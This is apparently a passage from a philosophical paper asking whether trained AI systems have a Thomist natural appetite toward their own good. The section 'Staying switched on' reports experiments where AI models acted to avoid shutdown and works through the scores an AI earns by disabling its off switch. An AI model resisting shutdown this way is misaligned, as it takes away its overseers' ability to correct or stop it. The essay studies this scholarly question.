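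Above all, the numbers do nothing until somebody runs the training. A model can serve as the pattern for another model only as a house can for another house, which a builder still has to build. A model that could train its successors without help would be more like the self-reproducing automata that Stavrianeas considers, and would revive the dispute about where the first one came from. For now, trained models fail Antiphon's test. A stone also fails it, since it leaves no offspring, but Aquinas still thought that a stone has an inclination of its own.

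## Would such an inclination be toward the system's own good?

Even if a trained network has an inclination of its own, it would not necessarily be better off for getting what it is inclined toward. Water runs downhill, but few people now think that reaching the bottom is good for the water. To show that a system has an appetite for its own good, we would have to show both that it tends toward something and that this is good for it. Aquinas thought that in natural things, showing the tendency is enough to prove the good.

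### From tendency to good

His shortest argument for this is that a thing tends only toward what suits it, and what suits a thing is good for it. But "suits" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, whatever a thing tends toward suits it, as rust suits iron, because a thing with a different makeup would have tended toward something else. In the strong sense, something suits a thing if it completes or preserves it, as water does a vine. It is easy to accept that things tend toward what suits them in the weak sense, but only what suits a thing in the strong sense is plausibly good for it.

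Other arguments in the same chapter come closer to the strong sense. Aquinas says that every action is directed in some way toward existence, either by preserving the individual or the species or by bringing something new into being. He adds that all natural agents resist destruction with whatever power they have.

In *Question Twenty-Two*, Aquinas says that existence is fully desirable only together with the other perfections a thing ought to have. An oak's good therefore includes growing leaves and bearing acorns as well as staying alive. We know roughly what a complete oak is like, so we can say what is good for one, but it is much less clear what a complete neural network would be.

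Another argument in the chapter starts from the premise that a natural agent doesn't choose its own end. Something else sets the end, and whoever sets an end does so because it seems good. In Vernon Bourke's translation, "some appetite" determines the agent's end. An older translation, *That every Agent acts to some Good*, calls it a natural appetite, which suggests that the agent's own tendency sets the end. Bourke's version fits the argument better, but the argument then shows only that the end seems good to whoever set it. Aquinas trusted God to give oaks ends that are good for oaks, but engineers usually choose a network's objective because they expect it to be good for customers or the company.

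### Who gains when a chess program wins?

A chess program rates the positions it can reach and plays the move with the best rating. Suppose it rates three moves at 1.2, 0.3 and −9, where one point is worth a pawn and the −9 move loses the queen. It plays the move rated 1.2. If a programmer reverses the sign of every rating, the program gives up its queen and from then on plays to lose, with the same skill as before.

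Nothing in the program altered to lose is broken, and a parent who wanted a child to win might prefer it. By contrast, if a mutation made an oak shed its leaves every May, the oak would be sick, and we could discover this by studying oaks, without asking what anybody wanted them for. The losing program is bad only if somebody wanted it to win, so winning looks more like usefulness than like the program's own perfection.

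In the second book of the *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas distinguishes operations that stay in the agent and perfect it, such as sensing, understanding and willing, from those that pass into something else and perfect that instead, such as heating, cutting and building. So when he says that every agent acts for a good, he doesn't always mean the agent's own good. A language model's writing seems to belong with building, because revising an essay well improves the essay but leaves the model unchanged.

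The distinction doesn't settle the matter, because fire also heats other things, and Aquinas still says it has a natural appetite. He explains this by saying that an agent tends to produce something like itself, as fire spreads fire. A chess program doesn't produce more chess programs by winning. When winning programs spread, it is because people copy them.

The chess program's search through millions of positions stays inside the machine and may be the program's real activity, but Aquinas's examples of operations that perfect the agent all involve knowing or wanting. Unless the search is a kind of thinking, it is only a long series of physical changes in memory cells, which are more like heating. The separate Thomist argument that machines don't think becomes relevant here, because understanding chess would perfect any machine capable of it.

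Predicting text is a slightly different case, because training scores the prediction itself. A common score is

loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3. It is tempting to call a low loss the model's flourishing. But when someone uses the finished model to write a letter, no actual next word exists yet, so there is no loss to be low. Nor do good predictions leave the finished weights in better condition, whereas a vine that takes in water is healthier afterwards.

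In the *Summa*, Aquinas compares art with prudence, the virtue of choosing well in life. Prudence perfects the person who has it, while the good of an art lies in the product. He says a knife would itself have to act well only if acting were proper to knives, but knives have no control over what they do. This counts against Tabaczek's suggestion that a medical system might have machine prudence, since the system's accuracy would be a merit of its engineers' product. It doesn't count against natural appetite, because a stone has no control over its falling either.

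In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, a defense of the view that even plants and fungi have a good of their own, the philosopher Parisa Moosavi offers a way to sort these cases by who benefits when something reaches its end. Eyes are for seeing, but the person, not the eyes, benefits from it. Moosavi calls an end derivative if it counts as an end only because it serves somebody else. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but we call only the carrying its function because that is what we want from it. A car would therefore have no ends if people vanished, though a lion or a tree still would.

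The test also works for living things that people have bred for their own use. Breeders gave Merino sheep long wool because they wanted cloth, so producing wool for cloth is a derivative end. Staying alive is still the sheep's own end, and its legs and heart serve the sheep.

By this test, winning does not serve a chess program's own good. But the test depends on Moosavi's view that calling something a function already assumes that somebody benefits from it, and many philosophers of biology reject this. Moosavi's main opponent, John Basl, bases a thing's ends on the selection process that produced it, and concludes that machines have interests too. A trained network fits Basl's account rather well, since training kept the weights that lowered the loss.

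Moosavi answers with an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash the stick creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, yet nobody thinks the stick is better off. This seems a good reply. Even if lower losses explain why a network has its weights, a low loss need not be good for the network.

The agent that ran past the coin is a harder case for Aquinas than any of these, because its running to the right benefits nobody. Moosavi can say that the running therefore isn't a function. Aquinas holds that whatever a natural thing has a definite tendency toward is good for it, so he would have to deny that the agent's tendency is natural or say that the running is good for the agent, though it is hard to see how it could be. A Thomist who counts such learned tendencies as natural inclinations therefore has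 to give up, at least for machines, the principle that a natural inclination is always toward a thing's own good.

### Staying switched on

Aquinas thinks existence is the one good that everything seeks, so self-preservation is the most likely place to find a machine's appetite for its own good. In experiments, some AI models have acted to stop people from shutting them down. If everything that exists tends to keep existing, this behavior might come from natural appetite.

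The evidence doesn't establish that such an inclination would be toward the system's own good. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". They think the studies don't yet show whether the models were seeking survival as a means to some goal, role-playing or following instructions. In one set of scenarios, a harmful act was the model's only way to protect its goal, so the researchers may have been measuring problem-solving. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, treats the behaviour as real but attributes it to pursuing a goal with tools and some awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

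Fourie gives this kind of explanation an Aristotelian form, using hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if a given end can't be reached without it. If people are to sleep on a bed, for example, it must be stable, roughly level and a sensible height. Wood has no tendency to be any of these things, so the requirements come from the end that the carpenter imposed. Similarly, if engineers impose an end that takes time to reach, the system has to stay in operation, whether or not anyone thought of that.

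Suppose a system earns one point for each hour of work on a ten-hour job, and its operator plans to switch it off after four hours. It earns 4 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it spends an hour disabling it. On a four-hour job, it earns 4 points if it leaves the switch alone and only 3 if it disables it. This is why Fourie suggests that shorter planning horizons would reduce the need for self-preservation. If the system's job were to shut itself down by noon, it would fail by staying on.

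Aquinas makes a similar point in *Question Twenty-Two* when he explains why all things seek peace. He says that anything that desires something also desires, by the same appetite, the removal of obstacles to it. A shutdown is an obstacle to almost any task. So even a Thomist who grants that a system has an appetite for its task doesn't have to attribute to it a separate appetite for existence.

Readers may take "necessity" to mean more than Fourie's account can establish. A house needs beams, but that doesn't mean anyone will supply them. We can learn from hypothetical necessity what a system must do to succeed, but we have to look at its training and planning to learn whether it will do it.

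### Derived drives and natural ones

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, tries to distinguish survival as a final goal from survival as a means. One kind of agent maximises how long it can expect to exist, while the other maximises reward and stays in existence only because that helps. Since the two can behave the same way, Altman argues that watching them isn't enough to tell them apart.

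Altman instead fits a statistical model to records of what the agents did, then measures how strongly two halves of the model's hidden variables depend on each other. The test separated the two kinds of agent perfectly in small grid worlds where Altman already knew their goals, though it wrongly flagged 40% of one set of control agents. But it still relies on records of states, actions and rewards, so it would give the same result for two agents with identical records, which are the cases that made the problem hard.

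Even a perfect test of whether a drive serves some further goal wouldn't answer the Thomist's question, which is whether the drive follows from the thing's own form. A programmer can give an agent survival as its final goal. The agent's drive to survive then doesn't derive from any of its other goals, but it still came from outside, as a bed's purpose does.

A simpler test is to change the task so that staying on no longer helps. If the system then stops resisting, its drive was probably derived. If it keeps resisting, the result is harder to interpret, because a trained habit can outlast its usefulness. Langosco and colleagues' agent, for example, kept collecting keys when it already had more than enough.

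Aquinas says that natural agents resist destruction, but switching a model off destroys nothing, since the weights stay in storage. Avoiding shutdown therefore protects the task more than the system. Resistance to deletion, or to retraining that would replace the weights, would be closer to what Aquinas had in mind. A model also does nothing for its own upkeep between tasks, unlike an oak, which takes up water and renews its bark even when nothing threatens it.

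If hypothetical necessity explains a machine's self-preservation, it might seem to explain away an animal's too. Fourie points out that Aristotle applies the idea to natural ends as well as imposed ones. A dog must eat if it is to live, and a biologist might add that it must live if it is to breed. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way to spawn and die soon afterwards, as if their survival were only a means to breeding. If a drive that serves a further end can't be an animal's own, then salmon have no drive of their own to survive.

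That conclusion doesn't follow, because hypothetical necessity connects means to an end, wherever that end came from. Aquinas can also account for the salmon, since he says that actions may preserve the species instead of the individual. But because hypothetical necessity leaves the source of the end open, Fourie's account shows only that a system could resist shutdown without having an intrinsic end. For the further claim that AI systems have none, Fourie relies on the standard argument that they are artifacts with imposed ends.

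The difference between a dog and a chess program is clearer when we ask, as Moosavi does, who benefits. A dog eats to live, and its living is good for the dog. A chess program stays on to play, and plays to win, but its winning is good only for whoever wanted a strong opponent.

### Four positions and what they cost

A Thomist can deny that a learning system has any appetite beyond those of its materials. Fourie comes close to this in treating words like "pursuit" as functional descriptions when we apply them to AI. The position fits most of what Aquinas wrote about artifacts, and evidence of self-preservation doesn't count against it. But a trained network acts from a lasting form within it, which is the only condition *Question Twenty-Two* sets for the stone to have an inclination. Someone who denies that the network has one must therefore add a condition, such as that the form belong to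 a single substance or come with the thing's nature, and defend it in hard cases such as the magnetised needle. They also need another way to describe what the network does, since the inclinations of silicon don't explain why an agent runs to the right.

A milder position is that such systems have appetites by analogy. Thomists often point out that we call a diet healthy because it makes people healthy, though the diet itself is never well or ill. If a program "seeks" victory only in this sense, the seeking belongs to the people who use it, and the position hardly differs from denying that the program has an appetite. The analogy might instead mean that the machine contains something that really resembles an appetite. But even a stone has natural appetite, which requires neither life nor awareness, so it is hard to say what the stone has that the machine lacks.

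Cavallin's position, that people might one day make an AI system that was a substance, requires the least change in doctrine, because Aquinas already says that bakers make bread with a substantial form. It doesn't imply that present systems have a good of their own, and it needs an agreed test for when a new substance exists, which Thomists don't have. Its supporters may not expect that the good of a made substance would follow from its substantial form, not from what its makers wanted it to do. If someone grew a living computer and taught it chess, its own good would presumably be nourishment and repair. Winning would serve its makers' purposes, as the Merino's wool serves its breeders', so the makers could harm the computer even while it played very well.

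The last position revises the doctrine of artificial forms so that some arrangements made by art give a thing real inclinations, even though the arrangements are only accidental. Cajetan took a step in this direction when he allowed that shape helps cause an action. The revision fits the experiments on learned goals best, and it also explains the hollow steel ball. But it makes it hard to say which artifacts have inclinations and which don't. If a network has an inclination because of its weights, a thermostat seems to have one because of its metal strip, and so does a set mousetrap.

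Basl accepts a result of this sort and says that the interests of machines never matter morally, but Moosavi complains that he doesn't adequately explain why. A Thomist who followed Basl would also weaken Aquinas's reply to the ancient materialists. Aquinas said they had mistaken an oak's form for the kind of form a bed has, which is less convincing if a bed's form can do more of what an oak's form does. The revision also doesn't give the system a good of its own, because an accidental form perfects the thing that has it, and if that thing is only silicon and copper, winning at chess does nothing to perfect it.

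### Stones, plants and moral claims

Natural appetite would not by itself give a machine much of a moral claim. An arch may keep its top stone from following its natural inclination to fall for eight hundred years, and nobody thinks the masons wronged the stone. For Aquinas, natural appetites frustrate one another all the time. Fire spreads by consuming wood, and he says that when one thing perishes another comes into being. So frustrating a natural appetite can't be wrong in itself.

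*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, an online reply to the case for AI welfare, asks how losing could harm a chess engine that feels nothing. Aquinas wouldn't accept that harm requires feeling, since drought is bad for an oak, which feels nothing. But he could agree that losing doesn't harm the engine, because it doesn't damage the engine or leave it less complete.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) accept that growing is in a sense good for plants themselves, but deny that plants therefore have wellbeing. They reserve that word for goods that we must consider in moral decisions, and note that all the major theories of wellbeing connect it with mental life. They argue that some AI agents built on language models do have wellbeing. Their argument starts from whether such agents have beliefs, desires or pleasures, so it requires much more than the appetite Aquinas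 finds in stones.

*A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (2018) sets a less demanding standard. It ranks things by moral status and places anything with a good of its own above the lowest level, though below creatures that can feel. On that scale, it would matter a little whether a system's inclination was toward its own good. Moosavi more cautiously says that having a good of one's own is at best necessary for mattering morally, which leaves open whether even a tree has any claim on us. On both views, tending toward something is not enough for moral standing, so an agent that runs to the right for nobody's benefit would have no more claim on us than the stone in the arch.
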